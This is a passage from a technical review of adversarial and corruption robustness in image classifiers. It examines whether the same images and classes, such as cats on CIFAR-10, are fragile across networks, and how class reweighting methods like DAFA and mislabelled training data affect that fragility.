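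These survivors were also unusually robust on networks that were not used to select them. Under the same attack, accuracy on a sample of the survivors was 54% for VGG-16, 55% for MobileNet, 58% for MnasNet and 41% for ShuffleNet. On a sample of the other photographs, it was 0% for all four. A photograph that is robust on three networks is therefore much more likely to be robust on a fourth, though each new network misclassified around half of the survivors.

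Some of the 15,554 images may have survived because the attack was too weak. On ResNet-50, PGD at 0.02 reduced accuracy on a sample of them to about 44%, so label-changing perturbations of that size existed for more than half of the sample. FGSM at 0.04 and DDN, a minimum-norm attack, both left accuracy at 100%. They missed perturbations that PGD found, perhaps because of the vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein identified in very confident networks. PGD at 0.01 may also have missed some.

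Raina and Gales trained small detectors to recognise attackable or robust images, as defined by the FGSM thresholds of 0.05 and 0.39. Each detector used the internal representation of one of three CIFAR networks (a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet). They then averaged the detectors' outputs and tested whether the average could identify attackable and robust images for a fourth network, a wide ResNet that was not used to train the detectors. For comparison, they also tried using only the networks' confidence in their predictions.

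They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that really belong to the group) with recall (the share of the group that the method flags). It runs from 0 to 1:

| Images to find | Dataset | Detectors | Confidence of the three known networks | Confidence of the fourth network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable for the fourth network | CIFAR-10 | 0.683 | 0.693 | 0.681 |
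| | CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.845 | 0.851 |
| Attackable for all four | CIFAR-10 | 0.682 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.831 | 0.792 | 0.827 |
| Robust for the fourth network | CIFAR-10 | 0.435 | 0.501 | 0.502 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.385 | 0.134 | 0.161 |
| Robust for all four | CIFAR-10 | 0.251 | 0.030 | 0.090 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.565 | 0.026 | 0.074 |

The detectors did best at finding images that were attackable or robust for all four networks, which is the task Raina and Gales designed them for. For the fourth network alone, confidence did slightly better on CIFAR-10. The confidence of the other three networks predicted the fourth network's attackable images a little better than its own confidence did.

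The high F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a method that labels every image attackable already scores $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of images that are attackable. If half of them are, that is 0.67. Raina and Gales report the best score over all thresholds, and one possible threshold flags every image, so no method could score lower than this.

For the same reason, a very low score limits how many such images there can be. For images that were attackable on the fourth network but on none of the other three, one method's best F1 on CIFAR-10 was 0.006, so such images can make up at most about 0.3% of the test set. If half of the images were attackable for each network and the networks were unrelated, the share would be about 6%. This low limit is better evidence of agreement than the scores near 0.7. On CIFAR-100 the limit is 0.9%, which is weaker evidence if most images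 there were attackable for every network.

When the attack was PGD instead of FGSM, with thresholds adjusted to match, the detectors were worse at identifying robust images than attackable ones. Their F1 for images robust on all four networks was 0.048 on CIFAR-10 and 0.233 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.777 and 0.893 for images attackable on all four.

### The same ranking at different levels

Unlike categories such as "attackable", rankings don't depend on a threshold. Dong and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by learning stability, the share of training epochs in which a network classifies the attacked image correctly. They compared rankings across random seeds, lengths of training, three architectures (a ResNet-18, a VGG-19 and a wide ResNet) and three training methods (standard adversarial training and two variants that change the loss, TRADES and MART). The rankings were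 consistent across all of these, although the stability scores varied greatly.

Rankings by minimum perturbation were also consistent across seeds, methods and architectures, but less so than rankings by learning stability. This is the main reason Dong and colleagues preferred learning stability, although minimum perturbation measures fragility more directly. Part of the difference in consistency may be noise, because learning stability averages over a whole training run, while the minimum perturbation comes from a single version of the network.

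The agreement seems to depend on both the images and the use of neural networks. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work which found that neural networks learned the images in standard datasets in a shared order, but learned synthetic data in no particular order. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, learned even the standard datasets in no particular order.

One recent experiment looks like strong evidence against any agreement between models. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They then measured each network's certified robustness, which is the share of 100 test images that a verifier proves robust within the budget.

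The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but at a budget of 0.007, their certified robustness averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a second dataset, where the task is to tell whether an image of the surface of Mars shows frost, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. Le and Cao compared these figures with the largest improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. The biggest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals.

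The contrast with accuracy is partly a result of the design, because Le and Cao stopped training each MNIST network once it reached 99.4% test accuracy, which left little room for the accuracies to differ. They also used a single four-layer architecture. The 100 images were the same for every network, so differences in image selection can't explain the spread, but another 100 images might give a different figure.

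The verifier's time limit is a more serious problem. The verifier had five minutes per image, and an image without a proof by then counted as a failure even if it was robust. Average certified robustness fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. Unless most images happen to lie in that narrow range of distances from the boundary, this drop suggests that proofs were becoming too hard to find. Some seeds may therefore have produced networks that are easier to verify rather than more robust.

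Even if the whole spread is real, the models could still rank the images in the same order. Suppose that the minimum perturbations on one network are spread evenly between 0.006 and 0.009, and that each is 20% smaller on a second network. Both networks rank the images identically, but at a budget of 0.007, 67% of the images are robust on the first network and only 8% on the second. When many images have minimum perturbations close to the budget, a modest overall shift in those perturbations changes the score a lot.

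Le and Cao also split the 100 images into halves and asked whether networks that did well on one half did well on the other. On MNIST, the correlation was between 0.966 and 0.989, depending on the budget. On the Mars images, it was between 0.311 and 0.834. (In their discussion of related work, they instead give 0.963 and 0.455. The first figure matches none of their detailed results, and the second is the result for just one of the six Mars budgets.)

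On MNIST, a seed that raised certified robustness on one half of the images also raised it on the other half, which fits a shift in overall robustness. The correlations don't show that the networks rank the images alike, because they use only the number of images certified in each half. The Mars results are less consistent with a perfectly shared ranking. If all networks ranked the images identically, a network that certified more images than another in one half could never certify fewer in the other. The correlation of 0.311 suggests that some networks did. But at that budget the networks' totals had a standard deviation of only about six images, so a few images could explain the low correlation.

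A more direct test would compare the lists of images that each network certifies. If two networks rank the images the same way but differ in overall robustness, the shorter list should lie inside the longer one. Le and Cao report only counts, so their experiment can't show whether it does. For anyone who uses a single network at a fixed budget, overall robustness matters as much as the ranking. The most fragile images will probably fail whatever the seed, but those near the budget may pass with one seed and fail with another.

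### Shared images and shared perturbations

Two networks can both fail on an image without failing under the same perturbation. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of successful attack. Some exploit patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the class in the dataset. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same patterns, so these attacks should also affect other networks. The rest, which Crawford and colleagues call bugs, exploit irregularities in one network's decision boundary.

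To tell the two apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different seeds and averaged the copies' class probabilities, which gives $\tilde f$. For an image $x$ with label $y$ that an attack turns into $x'$ with predicted label $y'$, they compute

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,y'}}$$

The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the copies' average predictions before and after the attack. The denominator is the average distance between predictions for unperturbed images of the two classes. For an attack that turns a cat into a dog, a score of about 1 means the copies' predictions changed as much as they would between a real cat and a real dog. If the score is near 0, the attack is a bug, because it hardly affected the copies.

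Crawford and colleagues measured this for successful PGD attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The table counts an attack as a bug if its score is below 0.10, the loosest of their three cut-offs:

| Budget | Ordinary training: robust accuracy | Ordinary training: bugs among successful attacks | Adversarial training: robust accuracy | Adversarial training: bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
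| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

With a small budget, most successful attacks on the ordinarily trained network were bugs, meaning they barely affected retrained copies of it. With larger budgets, most successful attacks used patterns that the copies shared. The same shift happened after adversarial training, but at much larger budgets. At the usual 8/255, more than a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network were bugs.

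A further test suggests that bugs occupy small pockets. Crawford and colleagues made one set of attacked images with ordinary PGD and another with an attack designed not to affect the copies, then applied small random changes of the kind used in training, such as crops, rotations and colour shifts. The network still gave the attacker's label to 95.1% of the ordinary PGD images. It did so for only 3.9% of the second set, and returned to the original label for 85.7% of that set.

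An image can be fragile for every network even if each network fails on it under a different perturbation. The many bugs at small budgets therefore don't show that fragility depends mostly on the seed, because the measure concerns perturbations rather than images. At 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks were bugs, yet the network failed on 96.3% of the test images. If a retrained copy also fails on 96.3%, at least 92.6% of the test images must be failures for both networks, even if the two never fail under the same perturbation.

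The seed matters more when failures are rare. At 1/255, two networks that each fail on a third of the images could fail on completely different ones. The share of bugs doesn't measure how often this happens, because a direct attack on the second network may succeed where a perturbation made for the first fails. Measuring it would require attacking each copy separately and comparing which images fail.

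### Agreement across kinds of perturbation

Images rank in a similar order under similar attacks. On each of their three known networks, Raina and Gales ranked the images by the size of the perturbation that FGSM needed, and again by the size that PGD needed. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.84 and 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.90 and 0.95 on CIFAR-100. Both attacks follow the gradient of the loss. The correlations compare attacks on the same network, so they don't measure whether different networks agree.

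There is much less evidence about common corruptions. Liu and colleagues' test with altered contrast suggests that rankings may transfer poorly. Meding and colleagues cite earlier work that found error consistency of 0.48, 0.62 and 0.67 between networks on three sets of images unlike the training data, which is far more agreement than chance would predict. These values measure agreement on the same altered images, so they don't show that an image that is hard under one alteration is also hard under another.

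ImageNet-C has 75 corrupted versions of each image, so it would be well suited to testing whether the same images are fragile across networks and types of corruption. One could rank images by how many of their foggy versions a network gets wrong, then compare that ranking with the one for noisy versions, or with another network's ranking. The scores that Hendrycks and Dietterich designed for the dataset average over images first, so they don't show which images a network gets wrong.

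Some results cover whole corruption types. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) tested three classifiers that base their predictions on scores for named concepts. Here too, the models differed in accuracy but agreed on the order, with all three ranking ten corruption types identically on ImageNet at the highest severity. Gaussian noise was the worst, with accuracies of 5% to 9%, and masking patches of the image was the mildest, with 47% to 54%. But all three models use the same frozen CLIP encoder to process the image, so they are far from independent, and on a dataset of bird photographs they no longer agreed on the mildest corruption.

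### Predicting fragility before an attack

If fragility is partly a property of the image, it should be predictable without running an attack. Pestana and colleagues trained classifiers to separate their 15,554 robust photographs from as many of the others. A fine-tuned ResNet-152 was right 88.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A random forest, a much simpler method, reached 75.0% using only 72 statistics of the image's greyscale texture. Images with large differences between neighbouring pixels were more likely to be fragile.

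The logit margin, the gap between a network's two highest scores, was less useful. Pestana and colleagues found that many fragile images had larger margins than robust ones on ResNet-50.

The 88.6% may reflect differences between classes rather than between images of the same class. Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 396 had no robust photographs at all, and half of the remaining classes had seven or fewer. A classifier could therefore do much better than guessing just by recognising an image's class. Comparing robust and fragile photographs within each class would remove this shortcut.

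Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, predict the effort an attack will take from the geometry around the clean image. They studied an object detector, which finds and labels the objects in a scene, and attacks that make it miss a pedestrian. Let $g$ be the margin by which the detector's confidence in a person exceeds the detection threshold (on a logarithmic scale), $b$ the rate at which the margin falls in the steepest direction, and $\kappa$ the curvature in that direction. The margin after a step of length $r$ is then roughly $g - br + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa r^2$, and it reaches zero at

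$$r = \frac{2g}{b + \sqrt{b^2 - 2\kappa g}}$$

With $g = 1$, $b = 4$ and no curvature, the estimated distance is 0.25. With a curvature of 4, the margin falls more and more slowly, so the distance rises to 0.29. For an image with several people, Xu and colleagues take the smallest of the distances, because the attack succeeds as soon as one person disappears.

On two datasets of street scenes, this estimate had rank correlations of 0.975 and 0.922 with the number of steps that PGD needed. A high correlation is expected because PGD moves in small steps of fixed length, so the number of steps roughly measures distance. For TOG, an attack with a different objective, the correlations were 0.607 and 0.701. Of the hardest fifth of images for one attack, 71% and 80% were also in the hardest fifth for the other, compared with 20% expected by chance.

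The estimate can make attacks more efficient. On one dataset, giving more steps to images with larger estimated distances raised PGD's success rate by 5.78 percentage points compared with assigning the same numbers of steps at random. But Xu and colleagues used a single type of detector and computed each estimate from the gradients of the detector under attack. Their results show that a model's behaviour around a clean image predicts how hard that image is to attack on that model. They don't show whether the same image would be hard to attack on another model.

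## Which classes are fragile and why

Some classes contain many more fragile images than others. On CIFAR-10, cats usually do worst under attack, followed by dogs, while cars usually do best. The most likely reason is that networks learn similar features for cats and dogs, which leaves many cat images close to a decision boundary. However, the weakest class depends on the kind of perturbation, and most of the variation in robustness is within classes.

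### Class results under attack

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 twice, once in the ordinary way and once adversarially, and attacked both versions with PGD at 8/255. These are the results for the two classes with the highest errors after ordinary training and the two with the lowest:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
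| Error without attack, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Error without attack, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Error under attack, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Error under attack, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |
| Fragile share of correctly classified images, adversarial training | 73% | 54% | 30% | 37% |

The last row is calculated from the other figures. The adversarially trained network classified 65.2% of cats correctly before the attack and 17.3% under it, so the attack made it misclassify 73% of the cats it had got right. For cars, the figure was only 30%.

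Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training hurts the hard classes most. This is true in percentage points, since the error on unperturbed images rose by 23.5 points for cats and 4.3 for cars. In relative terms, the error grew slightly more for cars (by a factor of 3.4, against 3.1 for cats). They also say that ordinary training produces no such disparity, but their test can't show whether this holds for robustness, because a perturbation budget of 8/255 flips an ordinarily trained model's prediction on every image of every class.

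Class accounts for only a small part of the differences between images, despite these large gaps. The adversarially trained network got 43.6% of all test images right under attack, so the variance of the pass-or-fail result is 0.436 × 0.564, or about 0.25. The pass rates of the ten classes range from 17.3% for cats to 65.7% for cars. Whatever the rates of the six classes missing from the table, differences between classes can make up at most about 20% of that variance. The rest is between images of the same class, and may depend on things like how typical an image is of its class.

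Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, also found that cats were the most vulnerable class. Every CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so a shortage of cat pictures can't be the reason. After ordinary training, the worst class in one network was about 9 percentage points less accurate than average, even without an attack. After adversarial training, the difference was about 30 points.

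The pattern of high and low accuracy across classes hardly depends on the network. For each network, Benz and colleagues listed how far each class's accuracy was above or below the network's average, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. The similarity between architectures was always above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.83 on CIFAR-100 and 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the optimiser or the learning rate schedule left it above 0.97. Most of these comparisons used accuracy on unperturbed images, but the similarity was also above 0.92 among five adversarially trained ImageNet networks.

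The networks mostly confused classes that look alike. They mistook cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 groups of five related classes, and most confusions were within a group. For example, the networks often confused different kinds of people with one another but almost never with reptiles.

### Class scores for 17 robust networks

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, compared classes across 17 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, all trained to resist $\ell_2$ perturbations. They gave each image the score

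$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\,\cdot\max\Big\{s_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} s_j(x),\ 0\Big\}$$

where $s_k(x)$ is the network's output for class $k$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $y$ is the correct class. The score of a class is the average over its images. The cat had the lowest score in 13 networks and the dog in the other four. The car had the highest in ten. Averaging their results over all 17 networks gives this order:

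| Car | Truck | Horse | Ship | Frog | Aeroplane | Bird | Deer | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Vehicles score well and most animals score badly, but horses score as high as trucks. The 17 networks are not fully independent, since 11 of them come from four lead authors.

It is safer to treat $g(x)$ as a measure of confidence than as a certified lower bound on the perturbation needed to change an image's predicted class, which is how Shah and colleagues describe it. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by 100 moves no decision boundary, yet it can push $g(x)$ almost to its maximum of 1.25, so $g(x)$ can't be a certified bound for the network itself. Confidence is still informative, because Ngnawé and colleagues found that a similar margin tracks the distance to the boundary in most adversarially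 trained networks.

The gap between a network's best and worst classes ranged from 0.11 to 0.43 and was larger in more robust networks. Shah and colleagues see this as a conflict between robustness and fairness. But a network whose scores are all close to zero has little room for a large gap. Shah and colleagues also computed the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average. By that measure, the five networks with the highest average scores were instead the five with the least inequality.

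On ImageNet, two of five networks had a score of 0.000 for at least one class. These scores reflect poor accuracy more than poor robustness, because $g(x)$ is zero only when the network's prediction is wrong or tied. Even before any attack, these networks must have misclassified nearly every sample of that class or classified it correctly by a very small margin.

### Class results under noise and other corruptions

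The classes rank differently under random noise. Han and colleagues measured average-case robustness for each class and found that a standard CIFAR-10 network was much more robust on frogs than on aeroplanes. Those two classes have nearly equal scores in Shah and colleagues' results. On a dataset of clothing pictures, a network was much less robust on pullovers than on sandals.

Frog images may be robust because some networks tend to label noisy images as frogs. When Benz and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, their network labelled many images from other classes as frogs, and its accuracy was much higher on frogs than on any other class. A network that usually labels noisy images as frogs will usually label noisy frogs correctly, even if it can no longer recognise them. Han and colleagues used a different network, so this is only a possible explanation of their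 result. Even so, high average-case robustness for a class doesn't prove that the network recognises that class well under noise.

Dogs were the weakest class under most of the other common corruptions Benz and colleagues tried, especially frost and pixelation. Under attack, the same network was weakest on cats. Perhaps cats and dogs are close together for the network in both cases, and the corruption determines which is more often misclassified as the other. If frost makes both animals look more like cats to the network, accuracy will fall on dogs but not on cats.

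### Unequal spread

To explain the gaps, Xu and colleagues built a model with only two classes, in which one class varies more than the other. Each image is a list of $d$ numbers:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(-\theta,\ \sigma^2 I)\ \text{ for class } -1, \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta,\ K^2\sigma^2 I)\ \text{ for class } +1$$

Every coordinate of the centre $\theta$ equals $\eta$. Because $K$ is greater than 1, class +1 has a wider spread than class −1.

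The best linear classifier gives every number the same weight, so its prediction depends only on where an image lies along the line through the two centres. The centres are at $-\sqrt{d}\,\eta$ and $+\sqrt{d}\,\eta$ on this line, and the classifier has to choose a cut-off between them. Even at the best cut-off, more images from the wide class fall on the wrong side and are misclassified, because that class is more spread out.

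An $\ell_\infty$ attack with budget $\epsilon$ shifts every number by $\epsilon$ towards the other class, which moves the image by $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$ along the line. Adversarial training is therefore equivalent to ordinary training with both centres moved inwards by that distance, which makes the classes overlap more. The compact class is denser in the overlap, so the best cut-off moves towards the wide class and misclassifies more of that class's images.

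For example, put the centres at −2 and +2, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and let the attack move images by 1. The results are:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | −0.34 | 0.24 |
| Error without attack, compact class | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Error without attack, wide class | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Error under attack, compact class | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Error under attack, wide class | 25.1% | 35.2% |

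Adversarial training reduces the average error under attack from 25% to 23%. It makes the compact class much more robust and the wide class less robust, although the two were about equally vulnerable before.

The model explains why a training method that minimises average error may widen the gap between classes, but it doesn't fully match CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, the error rate on unperturbed images falls for the compact class in the model, whereas it rose in the real network, even for cars and ships. The model also doesn't show whether cat pictures are more spread out than car pictures.

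### Close neighbours

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, argue that a class's neighbours matter more than its spread. They adversarially trained one CIFAR-10 network on cats and four other animal classes, and another on cats and four non-animal classes. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second. The cat pictures were the same both times, so their spread can't explain the difference.

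Lee and colleagues then compared all ten classes. Robust accuracy was lower for classes with a smaller average distance to the other classes, but it had no apparent relationship with a class's variance. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with cats, because there are only ten classes to compare and the distances come from inside the trained network, which will represent cats and dogs as similar if it keeps confusing them. The researchers also changed the neighbouring class directly by training networks to tell birds from deer, horses or trucks. Accuracy on birds was higher when the other class was farther away.

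They also proved, for a two-class model much like Xu and colleagues', that the gap between the classes shrinks as the centres move apart. In the example above, moving the centres from ±2 to ±4 reduces the adversarially trained classifier's gap under attack from 24 percentage points to less than 2.

Distance alone can't make one of two classes more fragile than the other, because it is the same for both. In the two-class model, unequal spread creates the difference in fragility, and distance only changes its size. With three or more classes, distance alone can create a difference. If three classes with equal spread sit in a row, the middle class loses images on both sides, while each outer class loses them on only one. Cats may be in a similar position to the middle class, with dogs and several other animals nearby.

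### Moving the boundary between neighbours

If dogs are the main problem for cats, a remedy should move the boundary between cats and dogs and leave the one between cats and ships alone. DAFA, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, does this by giving each class its own weight in training. After a warm-up period, it records $p_i(j)$, the average probability that the network gives to class $j$ on perturbed images of class $i$. For each pair of classes, it then shifts some weight from the easier class to the harder one. If $i$ is the harder class, the amount is

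$$\lambda\, p_i(j)\, p_j(j)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength and is 1 for CIFAR-10. Suppose the network gives perturbed cats a 20% chance of being dogs and a 2% chance of being ships, and gives dogs and ships probabilities of 50% and 70% for their correct classes. The cat then gains 0.10 from the dog but only 0.014 from the ship.

All classes start with a weight of 1. The final weight multiplies the loss on unperturbed images of the class, so errors on cats add more to the loss. It also multiplies the perturbation budget in training. A cat weight of 1.1 raises the budget from 8/255 to 8.8/255, while a dog weight of 0.9 lowers it to 7.2/255. Training then pushes the network to label a larger region around each cat as "cat" and a smaller one around each dog as "dog", so the boundary moves towards the dogs.

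Lee and colleagues compared DAFA with four other remedies, which *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) also reviews. All of them modify the TRADES variant of adversarial training. The robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, under a strong attack, were:

| Method | What it adjusts | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES alone | Nothing | 49.80% | 21.31% |
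| FRL (by Xu and colleagues) | Loss weights and budgets, based on each class's accuracy | 44.68% | 25.84% |
| CFA | Attack settings for each class, and how training averages the network's parameters | 50.78% | 27.62% |
| BAT | The balance between attacked classes and the classes that attacks lead to | 45.89% | 17.82% |
| WAT | The emphasis on whichever class is doing worst | 46.30% | 28.55% |
| DAFA | Loss weights and budgets, based on neighbouring classes | 49.05% | 30.53% |

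DAFA raised the worst class's accuracy under attack by 9.2 points and lowered the average by 0.75. If the worst class was the cat both times, the model correctly classified about 92 more of the 1,000 cats and about 167 fewer images from the other nine classes. Most of the gain came from the loss weights, which raised the worst class to 28.10% on their own. Changing only the budgets raised it to 23.64%.

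The benefit was smaller on other datasets. On STL-10, which also has ten classes, the worst class's accuracy rose from 7.73% to 10.73%, while average accuracy fell by 1.4 points. On CIFAR-100, the worst class's accuracy rose from 1.33% to 2.33%, a gain of one image, since each class has 100 test images.

FRL looked better in the original tests by Xu and colleagues. Its strongest version lowered the worst class's error under PGD from 82.7% to 69.5% and the average error under attack from 56.4% to 52.7%, but raised the average error on unperturbed images from 15.5% to 17.0%. The two studies used different attacks and training setups, so it is unclear why FRL did so much worse on average robustness in the later comparison.

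Giving the weak class more weight can greatly reduce overall accuracy. In ordinary training, Benz and colleagues made errors on cats count 100 times as much as other errors. Accuracy on cats rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%. A network can raise its accuracy on cats by predicting "cat" for ambiguous images. They also tried a milder scheme that adjusts the weights after every epoch. In adversarial training, it raised robustness on cats by about 7 points but lowered overall robust accuracy from 48.8% to 40.2%.

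### Neighbours and data augmentation

Neighbouring classes also matter in data augmentation, training on altered copies of images such as random crops. Augmentation usually raises average accuracy but lowers it for some classes. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) reports that random crops reduced accuracy on about 12.3% of ImageNet classes, with a drop of 22 points for cassette players. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun found similar losses from weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that does not depend on the content of the images. They also found that using random crops when training a network on ImageNet lowered its accuracy on one class in a separate dataset of plants and animals from 70% to 30%.

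A change in training can shift the boundary between two classes. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cars and wheels. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars, and accuracy on the "wheel" class drops. This accuracy is measured on unperturbed images, so it doesn't measure fragility.

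Kirichenko and colleagues examined the confusions behind the largest losses in accuracy. About 53% were between similar objects, such as frying pans and woks, and 21% were between things that often appear together, such as academic gowns and mortarboards. Another 16% were between classes that are nearly the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and only 10% were between unrelated classes. Some of the losses don't reflect real errors. When the researchers accepted any label that human annotators considered correct, the number of classes that lost more than 4 points of accuracy fell from 83 to 37.

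*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* reports no pattern among the names of the classes that lost accuracy. The test was whether those classes resembled one another. The result doesn't conflict with the explanation by Kirichenko and colleagues, because each class can have its own close neighbour without resembling the others that lost accuracy.

The best remedy was again to change the training of the neighbouring classes. With standard crops, accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes was 53.9%. Removing the crops from the classes that lost accuracy, as Balestriero and colleagues had tried, lowered this to 43.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the crops for 50 classes that the network had started to predict too often, such as "car" in the example. This raised accuracy on the affected classes to 56.3%, while overall accuracy fell only from 76.8% to 76.7%.

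### Distance in pixels and in learned features

One might think that cats are fragile because some cat and dog pictures are almost identical, pixel by pixel. If a cat and a dog were less than 16/255 apart, a perturbation of 8/255 could turn both into the same picture, and no classifier could get both right under attack. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked this by finding the closest pair of images with different labels in four datasets. They measured $\ell_\infty$ distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1:

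| Dataset | Closest pair of a test and a training image | Closest pair within the training set | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

In every dataset, the closest two images from different classes are more than twice the perturbation budget apart, excluding a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with different labels in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. In CIFAR-10, the closest two are 54/255 apart, so a boundary halfway between them would be 27/255 from each, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255. Overlap in pixel space therefore can't explain why cats are fragile at that budget.

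Yang and colleagues also proved that classes this far apart permit a perfectly robust classifier. Let $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ be the set of all possible images of class $i$, and suppose that images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. The classifier picks the class with the nearest member:

$$f(x) = \arg\min_i\ \mathrm{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

An unperturbed cat image is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least $2r$ from every other class. A perturbation smaller than $r$ changes each distance by less than $r$. The perturbed image is still less than $r$ from the cat class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the prediction stays the same.

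However, this classifier needs every possible image of each class, and a real one has only a training set. A new picture of a cat may be closer in pixels to a training picture of a deer on the same kind of grass than to any training picture of a cat. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls this misalignment, and it can occur even when the classes are well separated. Such separation is also easy to get, because one very different colour value is enough for a large $\ell_\infty$ distance, and two different photographs nearly always differ a lot somewhere. Except for near-duplicates, the closest images with different labels would probably be about as far apart if the labels were shuffled at random.

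The distance in pixels between classes is an unreliable guide to how robust a trained network will be. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares altered versions of MNIST. Networks were generally more robust on versions whose classes were further apart, but their robust accuracy differed between some versions with the same distance between classes.

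The closeness that makes cats fragile must therefore be in the features that networks learn. A network that relies on fur, ears and four legs will represent cats and dogs as similar, however much their pixels differ, so a small perturbation may be enough to make it mistake one for the other. These features also depend on how the network was trained. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained with robust methods did much better on their training images than on test images, and they attribute the gap between possible and achieved robustness to current training methods.

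## Wrong labels and images that people also find hard

Flawed training data may also make some images easier to corrupt. Some training images have the wrong label, and a network that learns these labels may become easy to fool on similar images with correct labels. Other images are dark, cropped or ambiguous, and corrupting them might change a model's prediction for the same reason that a person hesitates over them. Both effects occur, but neither seems to account for most of the fragile images in the standard datasets.

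### How a wrong label can make correct images fragile

Suppose that a training image $z$ shows a cat but has the label "dog". Ordinary training usually continues until the network gives nearly every training image its label, including this one. A network's scores change gradually from one image to the next, so the network will also classify images very close to $z$ as dogs. The result is a small "dog" region surrounded by cats. For any correctly classified cat picture $x$, the minimum perturbation can then be no larger than the distance to $z$:

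$$d(x) \le \|x - z\|$$

If few test images fall inside the region, test accuracy hardly drops, and the damage shows only under attack.

The number of exposed images depends on the number of training images $m$, the share of wrong labels $\eta$, and the share $q$ of the data that lies within reach of a given image. If the errors occur at random, then

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{at least one wrong label nearby}) = 1 - (1 - \eta q)^m \approx 1 - e^{-\eta q m}$$

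If 1% of 50,000 training images are mislabelled, a neighbourhood that holds 0.1% of the data contains 50 images and 0.5 wrong labels on average. The chance that it contains at least one wrong label is about 39%, so an error rate of 1% could expose more than a third of all images to a wrong label nearby. More data of the same quality would increase that chance, to over 99% with 500,000 images.

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) gives an early version of this argument. It reasons that a classifier that fits its training data perfectly must have adversarial examples if there is any label noise. With enough data, the misclassified points take up very little space but lie close to almost every input. This would explain why random noise rarely produces one, while PGD finds them easily.

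Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned the idea into a theorem. Suppose that $N$ balls of radius $\rho$ together contain a share $c_1$ of the data, that each holds at least $c_2/N$ of it, and that no ball contains images of more than one class. Each training label is flipped with probability $\eta$. If the number of training images satisfies

$$m \ \ge\ \frac{N}{\eta\, c_2}\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$$

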